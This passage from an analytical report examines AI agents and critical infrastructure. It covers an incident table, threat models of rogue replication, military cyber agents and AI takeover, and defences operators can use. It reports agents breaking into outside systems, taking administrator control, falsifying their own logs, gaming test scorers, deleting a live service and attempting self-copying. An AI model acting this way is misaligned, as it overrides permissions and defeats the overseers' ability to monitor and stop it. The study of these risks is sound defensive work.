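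Neither study observed finished work or payments, so both may have missed some real use. RentAHuman says on its page at the start-up investor Y Combinator that companies use it to collect data for training robots, and that it has helped to run an AI-managed laundromat. These uses are plausible but self-reported. The public evidence suggests a small market with some automated customers and far more people waiting for work.

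### Hired workers as a means of action and a human gate

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that these services should be taken seriously even at their present size, because an agent that hires people gains their physical abilities, such as driving a car or moving objects. The agent would not have to take over a robot or a port. It would not need much money either, since the listings in February offered a median of $25 per worker.

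A hired worker also has to agree to the task before anything physical happens, and can refuse, ask what it is for or go to the police. Unlike an instruction to a server, hiring someone leaves a witness and a payment record. Hired labour is therefore slower and more visible than most of the control points an agent can reach.

How well the gate works depends on what the worker knows. A port clerk sees many shipments and can tell when one looks odd, but someone hired for a single errand has nothing to compare it with. Workers on RentAHuman saw only the description of their own task and had no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI had written it. One worker's refusal may also change little, because the median listing in February had 29 applications and a requester could choose someone else.

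An account with the display name "Clawdia", connected through the marketplace's channel for AI agents, advertised for someone in Barcelona to deliver a particular item to a particular person at an exact time. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that a human had reviewed the request, but could not rule out that a person was behind it. The errand may have been innocent, but a courier would have had no way to tell. If an agent posted the job, it was using the marketplace as intended, and the listing doesn't show whether the agent had its operator's permission.

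A marketplace can notice a suspicious request more easily than any single worker can, because it sees everything an account posts. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, because they were written after studying these ones. They also judged each listing separately. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that filters need to consider combinations of tasks, since steps that each look harmless can add up to something dangerous. It also treats liability for an agent's unlawful instructions to a worker as an open question.

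## What the cases have in common and where they differ

There seems to be no public case of an AI agent misusing a hired worker, an advertising account or a freight system on its own initiative. The cases in which agents exceeded, or may have exceeded, their authority involve computing clusters, a package registry, a cloud service and a government website. The table lists these by date, alongside accidents and attacks by people. The entries for leverage held are the least certain, because most reports describe what happened rather than everything a credential would have allowed.

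| Case and infrastructure | Who or what acted | How access arose | Leverage held | Leverage used | Time to detection | What ended it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 (stock trading) | Faulty software | Its ordinary job | Orders in US-listed shares, with no firm-wide limit | $460 million loss | Minutes, after missed e-mails | Firm halted the router after about 45 minutes | Regulator's detailed order |
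| Internet Research Agency, 2015–17 (advertising) | Propagandists | Accounts opened as customers | Ads to any audience they could pay for | About 3,000 ads, effect on votes unmeasured | About two years | Unclear | Facebook's figures on spending and reach |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 (electricity) | Human attackers | Break-in to office networks | Control screens of three companies | Power cut to about 225,000 customers | Months | Workers reconnected substations by hand | Official US account |
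| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 (payments) | Thieves | Stolen operator credential | Payment orders on a central bank's account | $951 million requested, $81 million lost | Two days | Checks at other banks stopped most orders | Journalists' reconstruction, partly disputed |
| Maersk, 2017 (shipping) | Malware from human attackers | Infected accounting software | Most of the company's computers | At least $250 million in losses | Minutes | Shutdown, then ten days of reinstalling | Company accounts and statements |
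| CrowdStrike, 2024 (software updates) | Faulty update | Company's own release process | Software deep inside customers' computers | About 8.5 million computers crashed | Within 78 minutes | Withdrawal, then repairs by hand | Company and Microsoft figures |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 (car manufacturing) | Human attackers | Break-in | Company IT systems | About five weeks without production | Unclear | Gradual restart | Modelled estimate of the cost |
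| ROME, reported 2025 (AI training cluster) | AI agent | Processors assigned for training | Training servers | Undisclosed amount of cryptocurrency mining | Unclear, over several runs | Not described | Developers' paper |
| AWS, December 2025 (cloud service) | AI coding agent, Kiro | Engineer's permissions | Unknown | 13-hour interruption of one service in one region | Unclear | Service restored | Company and anonymous staff, in dispute |
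| Monterrey, January 2026 (water) | Human attacker using Claude | Break-in to office network | Office network, not the plant | Failed logins at the plant's gateway | One to two months, by outsiders | Gateway's password | One security company's study of the attacker's files |
| LiteLLM, 2026 (package registry) | Human attackers | Stolen publishing credential | Computers installing the new releases | More than 119,000 downloads | 79 minutes | Quarantine | Registry's incident report |
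| Medicare portal, June 2026 (government website) | OpenAI agent | Break-in without an account | Commands on a statistics server | Read files, wrote a test file | Up to 55 days | Unclear | Company's notice, released e-mails, government review |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 (cloud clusters) | About 700 OpenAI agents | Exposed tokens, then a break-in | Administrator or machine-level control in several clusters | Copied credentials, code and some private data | About two days (Hugging Face), nine (OpenAI) | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons, company shut out the rest | Both companies and METR |
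| OpenAI research cluster, July 2026 | OpenAI agents | Break-in from the test environment | Administrator rights | Read 956 secrets, created accounts | Up to six days | Responders stopped the test and rebuilt the cluster | OpenAI alone |
| PyPI package, July 2026 (package registry) | Claude Mythos 5 | Ordinary user account | Any computer that installed the package | 15 computers, one outside database entered | Under an hour (PyPI), six days (Anthropic) | Quarantine, then the session ran out of time | Published transcript, company analysis, registry logs |
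| American water utilities, July 2026 | Human attackers | Controllers exposed to the internet | Individual towns' pumps and tanks | Lost pressure, some flooding | Quick where operators were locked out | Staff ran equipment by hand | Agency warnings and press reports |

### Where the differences lie

In every case that an AI agent started, the direct effects were on data or computing. People caused the blackout, the flooding and the idle ports. This difference probably reflects the agents' assignments, none of which involved a plant or a port.

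The extent of the harm depended more on whether people could run a system without computers than on whether the system was physical. Ukrainian crews and American water operators could do so, and Maersk's staff mostly could, but Jaguar Land Rover's staff could not.

Disrupting a system took less precision than using it for a specific purpose. The malware that hit Maersk only had to make computers unusable, whereas the thieves at Bangladesh Bank needed other banks to accept each order. The agents at Hugging Face and in the Medicare portal also had a specific purpose, but it was to get information, which explains much of why they used less leverage than they had. An agent whose task required changing things might have used the same access far more heavily. Kiro, which was supposed to change a live system, deleted one.

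Stopping an action was often much quicker than repairing the damage. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update far more quickly than the affected computers could be repaired, and the attack on Polish energy sites permanently ruined some control equipment. Several of the agent cases involved copying data, which nobody can take back. Those cases look mild partly because copying causes no outage.

For the same reason, victims may not notice. Anthropic reported in July that the two affected organisations it had reached had not detected Claude's intrusions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine in January, and Anthropic didn't find out until August.

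None of the agent-initiated cases has a public estimate of financial losses. The accident at Knight and the attacks by people on Maersk and Jaguar Land Rover each cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. But an agent with the same access as Knight's router could presumably have lost as much, so the comparison reflects the access involved at least as much as who was acting.

### Which incidents become public

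*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) lists 22 incidents in which an AI agent acted or tried to act outside its approved scope. Twelve happened in evaluations, six in internal tests, and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. Only one, the deletion of a live database in July 2025, happened in ordinary use.

Many of the 22 cases also share a test supplier or a weakness. Irregular built the tests in which Claude broke into real systems and supplied tests behind incidents with Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse Spark, so six of the 22 cases involved tests from one company. In 19 cases, the agent had an open route to the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. Most of the events happened between April and July 2026, and most of the disclosures came between July and September. Anthropic began its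 search because of OpenAI's announcement, so part of the apparent surge comes from companies looking harder.

Bouke writes the chance that any one attempt has an out-of-scope effect, e, as a × b, where a is the chance that the agent tries something outside its scope and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. We can't estimate either factor from incident reports, because companies write them after an attempt succeeds and rarely count the failures. Two experiments that Bouke cites counted both attempts and successes. In one, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so b was about a half. In the other, a model made such attempts in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three.

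An agent is also more likely to overstep if it gets more attempts. If each attempt carries a 1% chance of overstepping and a 1% chance of finishing the task properly, Bouke's formula implies that an agent allowed 10 attempts would overstep about 9% of the time, and one allowed 100 attempts about 43%. If the task were impossible and the agent never gave up, the figure for 100 attempts would be 63%. These inputs are invented, but the arithmetic helps explain why long tests with impossible tasks could produce far more incidents than short office jobs, even with the same model. Bouke calculates that a task no model had ever solved was about 47 times as likely as other tasks to come up on the message board of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

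The sample is even less typical because the agents in the Hugging Face, OpenAI, PyPI and Medicare cases all ran without the usual safeguards. Kiro is the only agent in the table that was a released product doing everyday work.

The reasons for the absence of agent cases probably differ by infrastructure. Researchers have tested agents on industrial systems, but only in simulations and on models. Payment systems have had little exposure to agents because agents still spend so little money. In advertising, harm may have occurred without anyone recognising it. Freight systems could be safe, untested or unobserved, and the public record does not show which.

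### How good the evidence is

The best evidence comes from cases that parties with different interests have examined. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR all investigated the July intrusion. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. It also acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its editing.

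Even a full log can be inaccurate. The agents had researched how to falsify their own records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Anthropic published the transcript of the PyPI case, so outsiders can check the company's interpretation. In September, Anthropic announced that METR had agreed to investigate all four Claude incidents.

Other cases each rely on a single source. Only OpenAI describes the takeover of its research cluster, and only ROME's developers describe the mining. Monterrey received wide coverage, but Small Wars Journal (2026) and much of the trade press were summarising Dragos's investigation. The two available accounts of the AWS outage conflict.

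The Australian government's own review treated the Medicare breach as real, and Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The AI Incident Database nevertheless still says the agent "reportedly" carried out the breach, and Bouke cites a 25 September news article headlined "Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal".

Many reports also omit basic facts. In nine of Bouke's 22 incidents, it's unclear whether the agent could have completed its task legitimately. Two readers of the same reports agreed on this question only 55% of the time.

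### The 2026 review of research on loss of control

Experiments provide separate evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that threat models treat as necessary for loss of control. It covers AI systems that seek power, meaning that they gather resources and resist correction, but not agents that are merely unpredictable.

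Three of the reviewers independently rated each study on three kinds of validity. They asked whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its result would hold outside the experiment. A study that failed any of these counted as "speculative", even if its finding was striking.

The review rated six properties "weakly plausible":

- agency, the ability to plan and act independently
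- strategic deception
- reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training awards success
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training
- persuasion
- self-preservation

It rated autonomous replication, in which an AI copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running, as "speculative" because the only two studies had conflicting results. It rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible", but stricter scoring would change that to "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

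Uuk and colleagues rate the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", a phrase that describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. The evidence was weak mainly because the experiments were artificial, and none of the 19 studies had high external validity. The evidence also covers only systems available up to mid-2025. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results. They also used AI models to look for weaknesses in the studies, and the raters may have seen the models' assessments before scoring, so the ratings were not fully independent.

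The 2026 incidents were more realistic than these experiments, but they had no controls. Uuk and colleagues suspect that researchers could never responsibly run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous properties, but in July companies accidentally ran something close to such tests. Some properties remain as uncertain as before because the incidents didn't demonstrate them. Anthropic found that Claude had not copied itself out of its test environment in any of the three incidents it first disclosed, and OpenAI's agents never set themselves up independently of OpenAI.

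Mythos 5 was confused about whether the internet was real, which fits the review's doubts about situational awareness. But the model did harm while insisting that its surroundings were simulated, which suggests that harm may not require situational awareness.

### Is access easier to obtain than to keep?

Several of the 2026 cases suggest that defenders can respond quickly. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package and the malicious LiteLLM releases within hours, and Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents within days. But an agent loses little when an attempt fails. In a statement quoted by Fortune, Hugging Face pointed to how quickly agents replace failed routes.

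The claim does not hold inside OpenAI's own network. Agents took administrator control of the internal software server on 26 June and kept it until OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July. On 19 July, other agents gained access with leftover key material. OpenAI notes that the agents could generate new administrator credentials whenever they wanted, so they didn't need a permanent foothold. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down all work with that family of research models, but then found another version, which it stopped on 29 July.

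The claim also fails where a system is given access to do its job, since nobody was trying to remove Kiro or Knight's router. The first half of the claim fails in Monterrey because the attacker never got into the plant's systems.

An attacker's access seems to last until somebody notices it, recognises what it means and can end it. That took less than an hour on PyPI and months in Ukraine. But even brief access can be enough to do damage, as at Maersk, where NotPetya needed only minutes.

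### Do human gates account for most of the limits on harm?

Bangladesh Bank is the clearest example of human review limiting the damage. Staff at the New York Fed held back orders worth $850 million, though partly by luck. The AWS outage also suggests that review matters, because the engineers had reportedly skipped the usual second approval. Hugging Face may be another example of review working, since nobody merged the agents' proposed change to its private code.

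Elsewhere, most of the limits were technical. A password stopped the attempt on Monterrey's plant, and a narrowly restricted credential kept one agent from reading a Hugging Face cluster's secrets. Chance also helped. Starting on 9 July, agents at OpenAI replaced a trusted program image in the internal software store with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems ran the replacement, but it doesn't credit a person with preventing this.

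People who could have intervened sometimes let the harm continue. OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that the test didn't need to stop, and at Meta some scam ads stayed up pending human review.

A human gate has to come before an attack takes effect. The crews who reconnected Ukrainian substations and the operators who ran American water pumps by hand made a great difference, but they acted afterward. Counting their work would make the claim about human gates look stronger than it is.

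## Threat models in which an AI relies on existing infrastructure

Nobody has yet reported a rogue agent that supported itself for long away from its developer's computers. Threat models describe what an agent would need in order to do that, or to cause a catastrophe in some other way. The main published models differ widely in their assumptions about infrastructure. In one, agents rent computers like any other customer. In another, the agent misuses systems that an organisation gave it. The most extreme requires an AI to control something like nuclear launch systems or chemical plants.

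### METR's rogue replication model

METR's threat model began with "autonomous replication and adaptation", which *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defines as an agent's ability to make money, use it to obtain more computing power, and install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on new systems. The definition doesn't require the agent to be able to steal its weights or escape from its developer, because it is also meant to cover models that have already leaked. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Anthropic used a variant that put more emphasis on hacking and deceiving people.

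In 2024 METR developed the idea into a threat model called rogue replication, in which rogue agents could earn very large sums and buy enough computing power to run many copies of themselves. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes in its summary of METR's work that such agents might also adapt to attempts to shut them down. METR concluded that there was no decisive barrier, but failing to find one doesn't show that an agent could do all this.

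METR later gave the rogue replication threshold lower priority. In late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) described plans for an industry-wide assessment of loss of control and treated autonomous capabilities together with the automation of AI research. Whatever METR's reasons, there is a good case for this change, because an agent working inside an AI company already has computers to run on and could do harm long before it could earn enough to pay for its own computing outside.

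In 2025 the models also seemed too weak to replicate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) estimated that to do so, an agent would have to handle tasks that take people weeks, but GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create a risk of rogue replication.

That gap has narrowed, though it's hard to say by how much. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it scored cheating. The model could handle tasks of about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, roughly five times GPT-5's figure, but more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to the technology news site eWeek (2026). The higher figure is nearly seven 40-hour weeks and would seem to pass the threshold. But METR doesn't consider its test reliable at such lengths, and cheating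 on a task doesn't show that a model can do it.

Income now looks less important than it did in METR's model. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is practically the same as acquiring resources, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face got servers and credentials without spending anything. Bollinger and colleagues also warn against assuming an escaped agent would pay for computing power, since it might use other people's computers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a laboratory prototype of a computer virus that runs its AI model on the machines it infects. Even an agent that did pay might not need much money. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent would cost around $75 a day, or about $27,000 a year, though many copies would cost far more.

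Copying remains the least supported part of the threat model. Agents tried to copy themselves to another machine in a handful of laboratory tests, but *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports no confirmed case outside controlled research. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) predicts that the remaining barriers will weaken because smaller open-weight models are improving quickly. The 2026 incidents support METR's view that agents can obtain computing power, but they don't show that agents can use it to sustain a growing population of copies.

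### An agent that escapes and an agent with a job

In research for Arcadia Impact, Bollinger and colleagues compared two threat models that differ most in how an agent gets its resources.

In this threat model, a power-seeking agent escapes its developer's control and accumulates computing power, labour, money, energy and physical infrastructure. It gathers these resources because they help with whatever goal it has. The harm is a side effect and doesn't come from malice in any human sense. More computing power also makes the agent more capable, which helps it to gather still more.

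An escaped agent might not need a copy of its own weights. Models increasingly improve their answers by doing more computation on each problem, so the agent could get much of its ability by sending requests to commercial AI providers. Bollinger and colleagues see this as an alternative to stealing weights. Such an agent would be easier to start, but also easier to stop because it would rely on a small number of companies that could cut it off.

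In the other model, institutional compromise, an organisation gives an agent access to powerful systems for economic or political reasons, such as systems that allocate a hospital's resources or manage an energy grid. The agent pursues its assigned target, such as lower costs, in ways that gradually depart from what the organisation wants. It needs no money or computers of its own. Its leverage grows as staff reorganise their work around its decisions, until overriding it would disrupt the whole operation.

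The incidents support the power-seeking model's assumptions about access better than its assumptions about motive. Agents have broken into outside systems and collected credentials, but METR traced the Hugging Face attack mainly to curiosity about a scorer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written before that attack, mentions no case of an agent taking extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Some of OpenAI's agents gathered access that might be useful later, which is a small step toward seeking long-term power.

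Agents have also shown some of the practical skills that a power-seeking agent would need. Bollinger and colleagues describe an experiment called CRUX, in which researchers asked an agent to develop an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded for about $1,000, with one human intervention that proved unnecessary. Partway through, it reorganised its work, without being asked, to cut its running costs tenfold. In a separate instance, an agent invented a phone number instead of asking its operators for the right one, and the researchers noticed only when they read the logs.

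The evidence for institutional compromise covers more cases but in less depth. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, studied more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of conversations with AI systems. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold over the period. The incidents include agents ignoring instructions, getting around safeguards and deceiving users. However, people choose which conversations to share and are more likely to post surprising ones. Transcripts also can't show an institution becoming dependent on an agent, which is what would make the harm hard to reverse in this threat model. The AWS outage doesn't show this either, since Amazon could restore the service without Kiro.

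Bollinger and colleagues describe a path between the two models, in which an agent with a legitimate job starts acquiring outside resources without permission. In June they cited assessments that deployed systems could not yet do this on their own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came close, though they were taking a test rather than running part of an institution, and they depended on OpenAI's computers throughout.

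Both threat models could apply inside an AI company, where agents already have legitimate access to the computers that an escaped agent would seek. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments but could not have made them robust against a serious effort to shut them down. Events at OpenAI in July were broadly consistent with this, though the company took until 29 July to stop the last version of the models involved.

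### Military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that AI safety researchers rarely explain how a misaligned AI would turn its goals into large-scale damage. In their threat model, a state builds a weapon, a fully autonomous agent that plans and carries out cyber operations, and then loses control of it.

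A threat model that starts with a weapon involves less guesswork about the AI's motive and targets. States already use cyberattacks to threaten electricity, fuel and water supplies, because cutting these off puts pressure on a whole society. A military agent would therefore probably be designed to attack them. Some states might also want a system that could retaliate automatically if their leaders were dead or unreachable. Dubber and Lazar think these incentives, together with fear of falling behind rivals, would push governments to deploy such agents before testing them properly.

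The most important infrastructure in this model is the internet. An autonomous tank that escapes human control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so Dubber and Lazar compare it to an industrial accident. Software needs neither and can copy itself. If the copies spread across many networks, seizing any one computer would not stop the agent, and defenders could never be sure they had found every copy.

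Dubber and Lazar admit there is no public evidence that anyone has deployed such an agent. When they wrote, AI tools could help with most stages of a cyberattack but were weakest at choosing and completing the final objective without human direction. They also concede that running a large model across distant computers is slow, especially over poor connections. They regard these as engineering problems that a well-funded state might solve within a few years.

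One of the three objections they answer is that autonomous agents are too fragile to cope with unexpected conditions. They reply that networks are much more orderly than a battlefield, and that even simple malware can do enormous damage on them. The 2017 malware NotPetya and WannaCry together caused more than $14 billion in damage, though neither could adapt. This reply looks stronger now that models have broken into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. But while NotPetya shows how fast software can spread, it doesn't show that software can survive for long. Maersk rebuilt its computers in ten days, and the malware could do nothing to stop it.

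Another objection is that defenders would notice copies of a model being moved because the files are so large. Dubber and Lazar cite several thefts in which hundreds of gigabytes left a network without timely detection. The 2026 incidents provide mixed evidence. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days, but Australia learned of the Medicare breach only when OpenAI reported it. Neither incident tested whether an agent could stay hidden from defenders who were actively looking for it.

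The last objection is that governments could ban these weapons, as they have limited nuclear ones. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would work, since states can develop cyberweapons cheaply and deny having them. Inspections are difficult because disclosing a secret flaw makes it useless. Code also leaks and spreads more easily than nuclear material.

The paper is more persuasive on why a state might build such an agent than on how much harm it would do. Dubber and Lazar use "catastrophe" to mean losses on an enormous scale, with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, towards the lower end. No publicly recorded cyberattack has caused losses near that scale. Attackers have cut off power and water, but people restored both fairly quickly. The threat model holds only if a military agent could prevent them from doing so, and no incident has tested that.

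### RAND's study of extinction

The American research organisation RAND set a much higher bar in its 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. The team examined whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, but not whether it would try to.

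Vermeer's team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and spread out. The team couldn't rule out the other two routes, but judged that each would be immensely difficult and that neither could happen by accident.

The study identified four things that an AI would need:

- an objective of causing extinction
- command of whatever physical systems would do the damage, for instance chemical plants or nuclear launchers
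- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

Vermeer says an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, but he thinks someone could plausibly build one that had them all, perhaps unintentionally.

The incidents offer almost no support for the condition about physical systems. There are no public reports of an AI agent controlling dangerous machinery without authorization, and the human-directed attempt in Monterrey ended at a login page. Nuclear weapons are probably further out of reach. Dubber and Lazar note that nuclear-armed states have publicly said they prefer to keep AI out of launch decisions. There is slightly more evidence on concealment. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face altered their own records, but they were hiding from a test's scorer and didn't need to fool a whole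 society for months.

An AI that met only some of these conditions for extinction could still cause "considerable devastation" if it had enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

RAND has also run an exercise that assumes rogue AI agents control physical systems. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by these agents, which control robots, drones, and water and power supplies in the scenario. RAND designed the exercise to study how a government would respond, so it provides no evidence about whether an AI could gain such control.

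### Does existing automation give an AI enough leverage?

Dubber and Lazar think the world's networks already offer enough leverage for an agent to cause a catastrophe, even without superhuman intelligence. The opposing argument is that any AI depends on people, electricity and repairs, so it would fail before it could do decisive harm. Vermeer's condition that an AI must be able to carry on without people is a version of this argument, although he applies it only to extinction.

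Part of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what counts as decisive. An agent that brought down a power grid would cause a blackout even if its own computers lost power too. Dependence on people therefore limits how long an AI could keep acting more than it limits the harm it could do at the start. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Dependence is a good reason to doubt that control would be impossible to regain, but a poor reason to doubt that regaining it would be extremely costly.

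To succeed using only existing automation, an agent would need access to many important systems at once and would have to cause damage faster than people could work around it. Past accidents and attacks by people are only partial evidence that this could happen. The incidents that spread furthest did little physical damage, while those that interfered with physical equipment were mostly local, and crews often got the equipment running again by hand. The threat is more plausible where operators can no longer run their equipment manually.

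An agent that also had to stay active would need copies that people could not find or stop. *The Closing Window* argues that shutting down a dangerous self-copying system after its release could be extraordinarily difficult, and mentions that RAND has considered responses as extreme as trying to shut down the global internet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that an AI would be much harder to shut down on personal computers scattered around the world than in data centres. It is uncertain whether capable models could run well on such machines, and slow connections matter most in this setting.

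The opposing argument works only if people can cut off what the AI needs. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) reports that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and that the International Energy Agency expects them to use about 945 by 2030. The paper isn't about rogue AI, but it treats power, cooling and grid capacity as firm limits on what AI agents can do. These limits would restrain an AI trying to run much of the economy, but would hardly restrain a few copies on ordinary servers. Even breaking into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network took little computing power. Running more copies would give the AI more computing power and make it more capable, but also easier to notice and cut off.

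People would also have to be willing to switch the AI off. OpenAI's staff let a test continue on 27 June despite an alert, even though no customer depended on it. A hospital or grid operator that relied on an agent would have a much better reason to hesitate. In Bollinger and colleagues' model of institutional compromise, people keep supplying the agent with electricity and repairs because they need what it does. The agent's dependence on people therefore protects them only if they can manage without the agent.

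The need for repairs is the strongest part of the case against lasting control by an AI. People had to go in person to restore Ukraine's substations and many of the computers in the CrowdStrike outage. Software can't yet do most of this work, so an AI that drove people away or killed them would soon lose the machines it ran on. It might hire or persuade some people to help, but it would need a great many of them for a long time. Capable robots could eventually weaken this argument. RAND warns about combining advanced AI with general-purpose robots, and recommends favouring specialised designs and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities.

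The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The July incidents, which happened after the report came out, showed that agents were already better at gaining access than many people had assumed. The incidents provided much less evidence about resisting shutdown, because the agents that OpenAI's responders removed had been trying to pass a test rather than stay running.

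## What operators can monitor and limit

Hugging Face detected the July 2026 intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, while OpenAI had records of the agents' reasoning but didn't know about the intrusion. Defenders often face this problem, because the company running an agent can see its aims and the infrastructure's owner can see its actions there, but few organisations can see both. Some of the most useful defences therefore don't require knowing the agent's motive.

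### What each operator can see and stop

AI developers see the most of what an agent does. A company that runs a model on its own computers can record the prompts, the model's written reasoning and every request to use a tool, and it can end a run or close a customer's account. In 2025, Anthropic detected a state-sponsored group using Claude against about 30 organisations, banned its accounts and informed the authorities, according to HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*. But a developer can see little of an action once it reaches someone else's system, and it can't see what an open-weight model does on other people's computers. Bollinger and colleagues point out that some developers also let business customers switch off the recording of prompts and answers. This helps keep customers' data private but leaves the developer with much less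 to examine.

Cloud providers can see which accounts start servers, how much traffic those servers send and who pays for them. They can suspend an account or disconnect a server. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged activity by ROME, an AI agent, before its developers noticed it. But providers usually can't tell what a customer's program is for, and a rogue agent's use of computing power can look much like other automated work.

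Banks have to verify a new customer's identity, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar requirement for American cloud companies with foreign customers. Such checks would make it harder for an escaped agent to rent computers under a false name. They might matter even more for companies that sell access to AI models, which people can currently use under a pseudonym, according to Bollinger and colleagues. But identity checks wouldn't have exposed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the agents used legitimate users' credentials. Honest customers would also have to hand over identity documents, and those without documents the company accepts may lose access.

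A package registry's operators can see every upload and withdraw a release, but they can't see what the release does on computers that have already installed it. They also can't easily tell whether a release came from the real maintainer or from someone using the maintainer's credential.

Banks and advertising platforms also can't be sure what a customer wanted without asking. A bank can compare a payment with the customer's earlier ones and hold it, and an advertising platform can pause a campaign whose spending suddenly jumps. But a shop's advertising spending may jump because of a rogue agent or a holiday sale.

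Utility staff, unlike staff at the other operators, can inspect a tank in person. Utilities can also disconnect a plant from the office network and keep it running, but they often can't tell who or what sent an instruction. In December 2025, CISA and partners from six allied nations published guidance on using AI in operational technology, with particular attention to agents that control physical processes, according to HSToday.

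Sharing information would help, since each operator holds a different part of the evidence. But one investigator Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought companies were "deeply unlikely" to share AI safety data voluntarily and that only regulation could realistically make them.

### Limits that work whatever the motive

The fullest official advice on limiting agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA announced on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA and four other cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). In this non-binding guidance, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access.

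Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, whether it is pursuing its own ends, making a mistake or following a stranger's instructions. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write to almost any file. Someone outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and having systems refuse any agent that isn't on an approved list. At Amazon, by contrast, staff reportedly gave AI tools the same permissions as the person using them.

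Working out what access each task needs takes time. An agent with too little access stops halfway and asks for more, which may tempt a busy user to grant full access. In another of the agencies' examples, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, e-mail and contracts to reduce friction.

A credential that expires when the job ends is of little use to anyone who finds it later, unlike the key material that OpenAI's agents left behind for others in July. The agencies also want systems to check an agent's permission at every request, so that withdrawing permission takes effect immediately. They recommend a central service for these checks, but if it fails, legitimate agents may stop working too.

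Spending caps and rate limits, which restrict how many requests an agent can make in a given time, work even when every request is valid. An enforced cap could have halted Knight Capital's router early. Rate limits can also interrupt long-running tasks, which gives an agent stuck on an impossible task fewer chances to overstep. Ordinary users mostly notice a cap when it is too low, for example if a shop's ads stop on its busiest day, but a cap high enough to never disrupt them gives little protection.

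Delays give people time to stop an action they couldn't undo. A week's hold on first payments to individuals would probably have saved most of the $81 million stolen from Bangladesh Bank, which noticed the theft within days. The hold would have disrupted the bank little, because it didn't normally pay individuals. The same rule could harm someone sending money to a relative in an emergency, so delays work best where a system can tell unusual actions from routine ones. For example, the agencies suggest holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

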